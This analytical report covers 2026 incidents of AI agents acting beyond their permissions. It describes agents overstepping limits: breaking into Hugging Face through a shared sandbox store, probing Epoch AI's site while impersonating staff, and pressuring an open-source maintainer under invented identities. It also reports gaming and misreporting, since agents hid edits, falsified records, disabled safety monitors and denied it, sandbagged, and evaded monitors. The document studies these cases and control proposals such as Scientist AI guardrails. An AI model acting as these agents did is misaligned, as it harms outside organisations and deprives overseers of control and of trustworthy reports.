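Later that July, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave them access to the live internet so that they could download software, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs:

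| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project that anyone could use. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

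Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its runs (21%), but those runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. That agent also left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. It is worrying that one bad run can lead to several more, but this also makes 21% a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would start misbehaving on its own.

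AISI acknowledges that its own choices contributed. It had removed safeguards that the public versions have, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

The rules were also incomplete. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had not thought models trained to behave well needed to be told not to deceive strangers. A human security tester would not normally need to be told this either, so the gap excuses little of what Mythos 5 did.

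The agents may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, though AISI describes its evidence on this as mixed. Anthropic addressed this in a later review by telling Mythos 5 that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic still found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model might not have believed the warning, but in that case a sincere warning from its owner wouldn't stop it in a real emergency either.

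We should not apply AISI's rate to security tests in general. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six that compromised real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

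### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a minority of cases Astra pursued actions outside its scope, even when the task stated that scope explicitly. Some of these actions were simulated supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on.

This looks like a contradiction of OpenAI's 0%, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out such independent findings. Both results can be correct, because the tests offered different temptations. If a test counts only completed attacks, its result also depends on skill as well as willingness:

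P(completed attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose Astra and Sol both attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 75% of its attempts and Sol in 15%. Astra would then complete an attack in 30% of runs and Sol in 6%. On these invented numbers, Astra would be more dangerous but no more inclined to break the rules.

Astra sometimes overstepped even an explicit scope, so vague instructions don't fully explain its behaviour. A defender could say that Astra had identified its environment as a simulation and treated attacking it as harmless, in which case the danger is smaller than the test suggests.

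A model can also look safer than it is if it notices that it is being tested. If a model notices half of its tests and always behaves well in those, a measured failure rate of 5% means it fails 10% of the tests it doesn't notice. Futurum Group reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests and evade monitors built to catch this. Its written reasoning is also shorter than Sol's, which gives monitors less to check.

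### Agents ordered never to give up

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, gave agents an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to ten nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems, and told them never to stop or give up. The 80 agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*.

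Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff but accessed no private data. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that about 40 agents began looking for administrators' passwords and records of past tests. When Epoch AI noticed, it opened a channel for the agents to write to its employees. Within three hours the agents had sent 36,411 requests to the site and 487 messages through the channel, some presented as coming from Epoch AI staff.

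Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs then agreed to continue with a copy of the website. Several agents looked for ways back to the real site and found new routes when Trajectory Labs blocked them. They also set up a place to exchange advice with one another.

The obvious objection is that the instructions encouraged this behavior. An honest agent would have reported that the problems did not exist, but stopping there would have disobeyed the order never to give up. Trajectory Labs replies that it never asked for intrusion or impersonation, though it admits that it should have obtained Epoch AI's permission and added more protection. The reply has some merit, because an employer who tells a researcher never to give up has not told them to steal passwords. Some real users will write instructions like these, so the experiment is informative about what agents do for careless owners, even if it greatly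 overstates what they do under sensible orders.

The agents that posed as employees seem to have understood their limits well enough to work around them, since an agent has little reason to impersonate an employee unless it has some idea that a stranger would be refused. This is a different problem from misunderstanding a request, as in the old stories where a machine floods a room because someone told it to fill a cauldron. Better understanding alone won't solve it.

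### Agents that behaved better, or gave up early

Astra behaved much better in ordinary settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that in realistic browsing and office tasks it was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take excessive access or get around controls. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic also considers its newer models less likely than Mythos 5 to take destructive actions. Both companies are judging their own products. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that results on mundane tasks cannot support broad claims about whether a model is aligned. The objection holds for a superhuman planner, but most tasks people give agents today are mundane.

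One experiment gives reason to doubt that agents always seek more resources. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two runs by a team based at Princeton. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The researchers encouraged the agents to use up their budgets, but both finished with hours left and more than half of their money for model use unspent. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day.

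These agents also ignored explicit rules, including strict limits on the length of the paper, but they were not relentless. An agent that leaves half its budget unspent is far from trying to acquire every resource it can. However, the researchers thought the agents were poorly aware of what they had available, and two runs can't establish how agents usually behave.

### What acting adds

None of these experiments ran the same model both as an adviser and as an agent, or compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. Sol and Astra are different models, so we can't attribute the gap between them to any one part of their training. But the results suggest that acting adds three things.

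An agent has many more chances to misbehave than a model that gives a single reply. A model that chooses a forbidden step once in 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving in a one-step reply, but a 39% chance of doing so at least once over 500 steps. The real risk may rise faster than this on a hard task, because each failed attempt leaves the agent with fewer permitted options.

Because agents can act, their bad choices can also have effects outside the computer. In its last round, Trajectory Labs cut the agents off from the internet completely. Some still tried to disable a fake control that appeared to be blocking their access, but they could no longer reach anybody's website, so they posed no danger to outsiders.

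Finally, agents act too fast for people to approve everything. Someone who spent five seconds on each of the 36,411 requests to Epoch AI's site would have needed about 50 hours to review three hours of activity. Reviewing only the steps that look important, in this case the 487 messages, would have taken about four hours at 30 seconds each. The reviewer could have stopped the impersonation by refusing the first message that claimed to come from an employee, but would have missed any attempted break-ins among the ordinary requests.

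## Unauthorised actions by agents in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Unlike in Anthropic's mailbox test, nobody had set up the situation to tempt the models, so the break-in shows what agents did when their makers expected something else.

Two detailed accounts exist. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the months before the attack and the company's response. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They took no payment and read the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential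 details.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent receives a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to the instructions, an agent that got the flag any other way would fail.

The test's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no route to the flag. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved.

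OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that some of it had rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way into where the library was stored, copied the code and earned the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time. The site had no way to do this, so the agent took control of the computer and changed its clock. Probing of this kind became more common over one of the model's training runs.

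This is good evidence that impossible tasks can teach a model to cheat, as we would expect from the update rule used for R1-Zero. It also fits the argument in *power seeking agents will likely be developed* that models will learn to seek access if access helps them earn reward.

### From a note about a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed environments with no direct connection to the internet, and intended each agent to work alone. But the agents all downloaded software from one shared internal store, and they discovered they could leave messages there.

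| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in the store asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the store; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
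| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds passwords for Hugging Face accounts exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's computers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who did it |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity prompts OpenAI to investigate |
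| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and announces this the next day |

The agent that started the July message board had an impossible task and was asking for ideas. It later passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production systems, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

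Hugging Face had ended the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's computers, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on another company's service.

OpenAI had already had two good chances to stop them. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance at the time, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company failed to act on several warnings.

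Finding the attackers' actions would probably have been harder for human reviewers than reading them. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the actions, according to the technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They were spread over four and a half days, and one person spending five seconds on each could have read them all in about 24 hours. But at OpenAI they were mixed in with the work of tens of thousands of agents, so a reviewer would first have had to know where to look. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

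### What the agents were after

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was running no such check. The agents spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of learning how it worked.

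Wijk and colleagues concluded that understanding the scorer was the main motive. They found that 97 of the 100 agents they examined, all of which joined during the busiest hour, had shown interest in the scorer, and 89 had shown interest in solutions or in other agents' records. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI's report also describes them as looking for solutions.

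Wijk and colleagues' conclusion is probably right, because they could read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the agents' aims from their actions. An agent that downloads another agent's test record might want the answer or a clue about the scoring, and the download looks the same in both cases. The gap between 60% and 30% is also too large to result only from which 100 agents were chosen. But GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

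Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test dishonestly, but their motive matters for preventing a repeat. Keeping the answers off the internet can stop agents from stealing them, but it would not stop an agent that already has the answer and wants to make it look honestly earned.

Agents also wrote in their reasoning that they were exceeding their orders. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

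A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to some data, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. Such scruples seldom stopped the hacking. None of the agents reported the attack to a person, and a search of about 1,300 records found at most six in which an agent considered reporting such activity.

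### Sorting the other incidents by cause

Every incident that reaches an outside organisation involves some failure of containment, so blaming the sandbox each time explains little. A more useful test is whether a careful person with the same instructions and information would have done what the agent did. Such a person would not have attacked Hugging Face. The main cause there was that the agent pursued a goal past its limits, and flaws in OpenAI's sandbox allowed this to do harm.

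Anthropic discovered its best-known case after OpenAI's disclosure, when it searched its own security tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations (Nolan 2026). Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026) lists access to a company's working database, the publication of a malicious software package, and scans of thousands of targets on the internet. Anthropic blamed a badly configured test environment, weak monitoring and wrong information that it had given to the models. A model given wrong information could break into a real system without recognising that this was forbidden. Human error was therefore the main cause in this case, but perhaps not the only one, since the headline also quotes a remark that one older model "continued attacking".

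In October, OpenAI described two coding agents that had weakened the software meant to catch misbehaviour. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat application, and it treated this as a reason to disable the alerts. The other agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, removed the monitor from a program it was moving, to match an example it was copying. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

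These instructions were only weak grounds for the actions, since most programmers would understand that "don't send messages" does not cover security alarms. The second agent also told its user that it had not removed the monitor, and nothing in the instructions could justify that. OpenAI told reporters that it had no satisfying explanation, and it does not yet know whether the models were overzealous or tend to evade monitoring, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. One way to find out would be to give agents similar jobs in which the software to be removed is sometimes a monitor and sometimes something harmless. If they removed monitors more often, overzealousness would not explain the difference.

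Starting in mid-May, OpenAI's agents also made over 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about programming, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI's statement does not identify the agents' task. The agents in the Hugging Face case began leaving one another notes in the same month, so one guess is that the edits had a similar purpose.

| Incident | Main cause | Reason for this classification |
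|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | A goal pursued past its limits | The agents recognised that the company was off limits |
| Claude at three organisations | Human error in containment | Anthropic misconfigured the tests and misinformed the models |
| Gemini agents at Epoch AI | An instruction that invited it | Trajectory Labs ordered the agents never to give up on an impossible task |
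| OpenAI agent that silenced security alerts | An instruction that invited it, weakly | The agent stretched a narrow order about messages |
| OpenAI agent that removed its monitor | An instruction that invited it, weakly | The agent was copying an example, but then gave a false account |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | Uncertain | OpenAI has not published the task |

Nobody who ran the agents wanted the result, so none of these cases was misuse by people. Such misuse could grow quickly, since OpenAI expects criminals to start using groups of agents deliberately.

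Some incidents involved public bodies. One concerned an OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal, and Anthropic's October disclosures included a false tip to police in Philadelphia. A false tip, like a blackmail threat, is only text, and a chat model could write one, but a person would still have to decide to send it to the police.

### Comparison with the predictions of 2012 and 2016

Tallinn and Bostrom both worried that a system working on a hard question might acquire more computing power along the way, and the Hugging Face attack closely matches that worry. The agents' instrumental goals in July included taking over a computer that another company's customer was renting, because it gave them easier access to the internet, and collecting passwords and administrator rights. Of the 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues examined, 66 had shown a broad interest in shared infrastructure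 or credentials.

Staying switched on is the instrumental goal that people discussed most, but these agents often acted against it. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks or end their runs, so that other agents could learn how the scorer worked. One went ahead after another agent asked whether it would accept "permadeath". A different agent hesitated because it had a large budget left and would lose its chance of passing, but it agreed after deciding that this chance was nearly worthless. Continuing to run was useful to these agents mainly because it gave them more time to pass the test, as expected of an instrumental goal. An agent with a better chance of success might therefore resist being stopped.

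Karnofsky expected a tool to make mistakes but not to deceive. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. They were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. This is consistent with what Karnofsky wrote about tools, because his tool had no score to gain by misreporting. It also supports Yudkowsky's reply that the danger begins when designers reward a system for how its output is received.

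The attack also shows a problem with Karnofsky's rule that nobody should let a computer act in the world until they are very sure it will help. OpenAI was running the kind of test that might provide that assurance. It did not give the research model to customers, and it tried to keep the agents off the internet. But a company can't learn what an agent will do without letting it act, so the rule works only if the sandbox contains the agent during testing.

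Branwen's 2016 essay anticipated another part of the problem, that many systems could fail together, though his example involved a hacker and the events in July did not. The agents were mostly copies of one model, so they had the same habits, and a message that persuaded one was likely to persuade the others. If each agent had decided independently, with a 50% chance of joining, the chance that more than 90% of 533 would join would have been practically zero. A company that runs 1,000 copies of one model should therefore not count on the well-behaved copies to restrain the rest.

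If OpenAI had given the research model an impossible task and let it only print a plan, as a tool would, the plan might have been to search for other people's passwords and use them. An OpenAI employee would have been very unlikely to approve that. On this evidence, acting without approval added a serious risk. However, OpenAI could not easily have had people approve the agents' actions, because it was testing tens of thousands of agents at once and some of them ran for days.

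### No lasting goal, but a project that outlasted its agents

Nobody has shown that any of these agents had a lasting goal of its own. In July the agents' interests followed the test very closely. One of the main organisers among them hoped that Hugging Face's systems would lead to the programs it had been told to attack, and appeared to lose interest when others found no connection. The agents showed little interest in the private data they took except as a source of clues or answers. A reader commenting on a Planned Obsolescence post gave a simple explanation: a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever is marking it.

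The evidence has an important gap, though, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. The clearest sign of a lasting goal would be an agent pursuing the same thing after its task changed. These agents all had the same kind of task, so their behaviour provides little evidence about whether they had lasting goals.

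The attack also shows that a project can continue without any single agent wanting it to. The agent that started the message board left its notes to a successor. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator control, which required no memory of the earlier work. Each agent returned to its initial state after its task, like the theorem-proving program that readers argued about in 2012, but the store kept the notes. Wiping every agent after its task therefore gives little protection if agents can write somewhere that their successors will look.

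The case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November stopped at an earlier stage, when agents wrote scripts that never ran. It was closer to a bad plan from a tool than to the break-in at Hugging Face. A count of incidents can therefore combine very different amounts of harm.

### How much the counts can tell us

When METR called for independent investigations of such cases, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Manifold Security, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, later listed 59 incidents in a public ledger. The two totals need not match, because there is no standard for what counts as one incident. For example, the Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident, or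 as 700 if each agent is counted separately.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. OpenAI is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expects the review to take months. In some cases, the models had used internet access in ways that OpenAI did not intend but had not broken into the organisation's systems.

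No one has published a rate of incidents per hour of use, which we would need to say how dangerous agents are. Manifold's 59 incidents would amount to one every 170,000 hours if agents worked 10 million hours in total, or one every 17 million hours if they worked a billion. Without the number of hours, we also can't tell whether agents became less reliable during 2026 or people used them more.

Most of the known cases come from training and testing, where companies remove safeguards, set very hard tasks and keep detailed records. This probably makes agents look worse than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and calls them preliminary. However, a company that uses agents for its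 own office work may keep poor records and never notice that an agent exceeded its instructions.

The median incident in Manifold's ledger took 70 days to become public. The true median is probably higher, because the ledger can't include incidents that are still secret. This bias is greatest for recent months, because a December count can include a November incident only if someone disclosed it quickly.

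Part of the delay occurs because companies don't know what their models have done. Anthropic found its three break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs, and OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it. But OpenAI knew about the German wiki incident for weeks and didn't disclose it until outside researchers published the evidence. It said that the case resembled others it had already shared, and that AI companies have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security breach. The second point is true, but the wiki's owners would have wanted to know either way.

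## Attempts to keep AI systems as tools

Some researchers still want to build roughly the kind of tool AI that Karnofsky described in 2012. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly held back some of their own agents. If Branwen's economic argument is right, such restraint won't last, because somebody will always gain by letting the system act.

The Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio leads the most technical of these efforts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. The paper argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only state how probable an answer is.

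### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and gives each theory *T* a weight:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T)

*D* is the data, P(D | T) measures how well the theory predicts them, and the length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Simple theories that fit the data get the most weight. An inference machine then answers a question *X* by averaging what the theories imply about a possible answer *Y*:

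P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose the traveller asks whether the motorway will be clear at eight. Under one theory, which has a weight of 0.6, the roadworks have finished and a clear road is 90% likely. Under another, which has a weight of 0.4, they are still going on and a clear road is 20% likely. Combining the two gives 0.54 + 0.08, or 62%. An ordinary network might use only the theory with more weight and answer 90%. Such overconfidence is more harmful when the question is whether a medicine will kill someone.

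A Scientist AI would also distinguish "someone wrote that the road is open" from "the road is open". It would observe only the writing and treat the state of the road as one possible cause of it. A language model learns to produce what people would write, including their lies and mistakes, whereas a Scientist AI is supposed to explain why they wrote it.

Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate both steps. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields and have not yet shown that they work at a larger scale.

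A Scientist AI is like the prediction function in Karnofsky's 2011 program without the lines that list actions and choose one. That function was the part that worried Jaan Tallinn. He now backs LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build a Scientist AI, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action breaks some plausible reading of the safety rules, and other software would block the action if that chance was too high. This would replace the person who approves each step with a much faster check, but the AI taking the actions would still be an agent.

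### What LawZero has published

LawZero began in June 2025 with more than a dozen researchers. TRT World put its funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) gives $40 million. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) is LawZero's fullest safety argument, and it turns "no goals" into a rule about training. The predictor may forecast what happens after people use its answers, but developers must never reward or select it because of those consequences.

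OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users would have broken this rule, because its training rewarded answers that users liked. The rule also forbids the common practice of releasing two versions, seeing which does better in use, and keeping that one. A company may only add what it observed to the data for a later training run. Competition makes the rule hard to sustain, since customers who drop one predictor for a more pleasing one are also selecting by consequences.

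The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of error before training starts, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is 100 million and *R* is unchanged, the limit is one in ten, which is too high to be reassuring.

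The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends on how small *R* and *C* are. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many false reports of safety that are consistent with each other, and random errors rarely are. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in the training rewards harm. Both reasons are plausible, but they aren't measurements. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or prompt injection. The paper sets requirements for turning raw text into labelled claims but doesn't give a finished method. LawZero has published a design and a conditional proof, but we can't yet compare the design with agents on cost or quality.

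### Steering, loops and lag

A predictor with no goals can still change what it predicts. Suppose it publishes a forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing. Customers stay calm, and the chance is then 5%. If it instead publishes a forecast of 80%, customers withdraw their money, and the chance is then 80%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy is no reason to choose one over the other.

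In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That question has a single correct probability, but for a world slightly different from ours. In 2026 they proposed that separate software choose among the consistent forecasts using written criteria that people can check, such as which forecast leads to less harm. This is a reasonable way to handle the bank example, though whoever writes the criteria then partly influences the outcome.

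A user can also easily put a predictor in a loop. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could keep asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answer, and feed back the result. In 2011, Tallinn described a "master" program that would do nearly the same thing, and AutoGPT later did this with GPT-4. A guardrail could block dangerous questions, but someone with their own copy of the predictor could leave it out, which is why Bengio and colleagues also call for laws and treaties.

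LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) allows for systems that act, but assigns searching and tool use to separate code that people can audit. The complete system could therefore act as an agent even if its predictor had never learned from the results of its own actions. This aim is narrower than Karnofsky's because it gives up the requirement for human approval and tries to keep goals out of the network.

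Long tasks are also difficult for the guardrail. The 2026 paper measures risk in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. Suppose the limit is 0.02 and an agent takes 500 steps that each add 0.01. Every step passes, but if the increases add up, the odds of harm rise about 148-fold, which would turn a risk of one in 10,000 into about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the whole sequence stays within an acceptable total.

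The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. Bengio said at LawZero's launch that the aim was to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train a system this way at the scale of the leading models. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he has acknowledged that most leading laboratories are still pursuing agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. So the plan may need money from companies that Branwen would expect to spend it on agents.

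Companies might still pay for the guardrail. OpenAI now runs automatic monitors on its agents, which add an estimated 20% to the computing used for the work they monitor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This substantial expense shows that a company will pay for a check that lets it keep its agents, but not that one would pay for a system that replaces them.

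The training rule could make the lag worse. It seems to allow rewards like the ones DeepSeek gave R1-Zero, because the correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it forbids rewarding a model because its taxi booking went through. If some knowledge comes only from acting, as Branwen argued, a Scientist AI would have to learn it from experiments that people run and record.

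### Limits on autonomy by rule

A legal limit wouldn't depend on inventing a new kind of AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides:

| Level | What the model decides | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The person |
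| Router | Which of several written paths to follow | The person decides how each function works, the system decides when it runs |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | The person decides what functions do, the system decides how to run them |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | The person decides which functions exist, the system decides the rest |
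| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

They would stop before the last level, because a system free to write and run any code could override the people in charge of it. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They used product claims, surveys, case studies and news reports to judge how each benefit and risk changes as autonomy rises. They recognise benefits, such as an agent guiding a blind person through a busy staircase. But they didn't count accidents, so their conclusion that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned judgement, though the events of 2026 have since given it some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where all four worked, 17 months after the paper appeared.

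The rule's scope is harder to define. In their table, Mitchell and colleagues classify any model that writes and runs new code as fully autonomous. That would include Claude Code and most of its competitors, which are the agents with the best evidence of demand. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition allows an agent in a sandbox, so OpenAI's agents would have broken the rule only when they got out. Lawmakers would have to either ban a popular product or rely on the sandbox.

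In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues for building tools instead of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. His limit would allow a driverless car, because it does one job, and a chat model, because it acts only when a person prompts it. Coding agents are harder to classify because their makers are improving all three properties together.

### Replies from people who expect or want agents

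Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think AI systems won't remain tools, and they regard this as a disaster. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It also argues that laboratories build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, though nobody had asked it to cheat.

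That is good evidence that a developer who rewards a model for results can't rely on getting an obedient tool, but it isn't evidence against a predictor that never receives such rewards. Bengio draws the same lesson about training but thinks people can still avoid the problem. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he wrote that agents had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

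Others think people will need agents for defence. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A defender who had to approve every response could not have kept up with the Gemini agents that probed Epoch AI's website. Bengio and colleagues partly accept this. In 2025 they wrote that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to protect it from a rogue one. They want to use a Scientist AI to find out whether a safe one is possible, so tools may turn out to be a step towards building agents.

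### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research cluster jobs that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. This came closer than anything else that year to turning agents back into tools. OpenAI later restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed jobs individually, but many were still on hold in mid-August.

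OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on 26 August. That run restarted two days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

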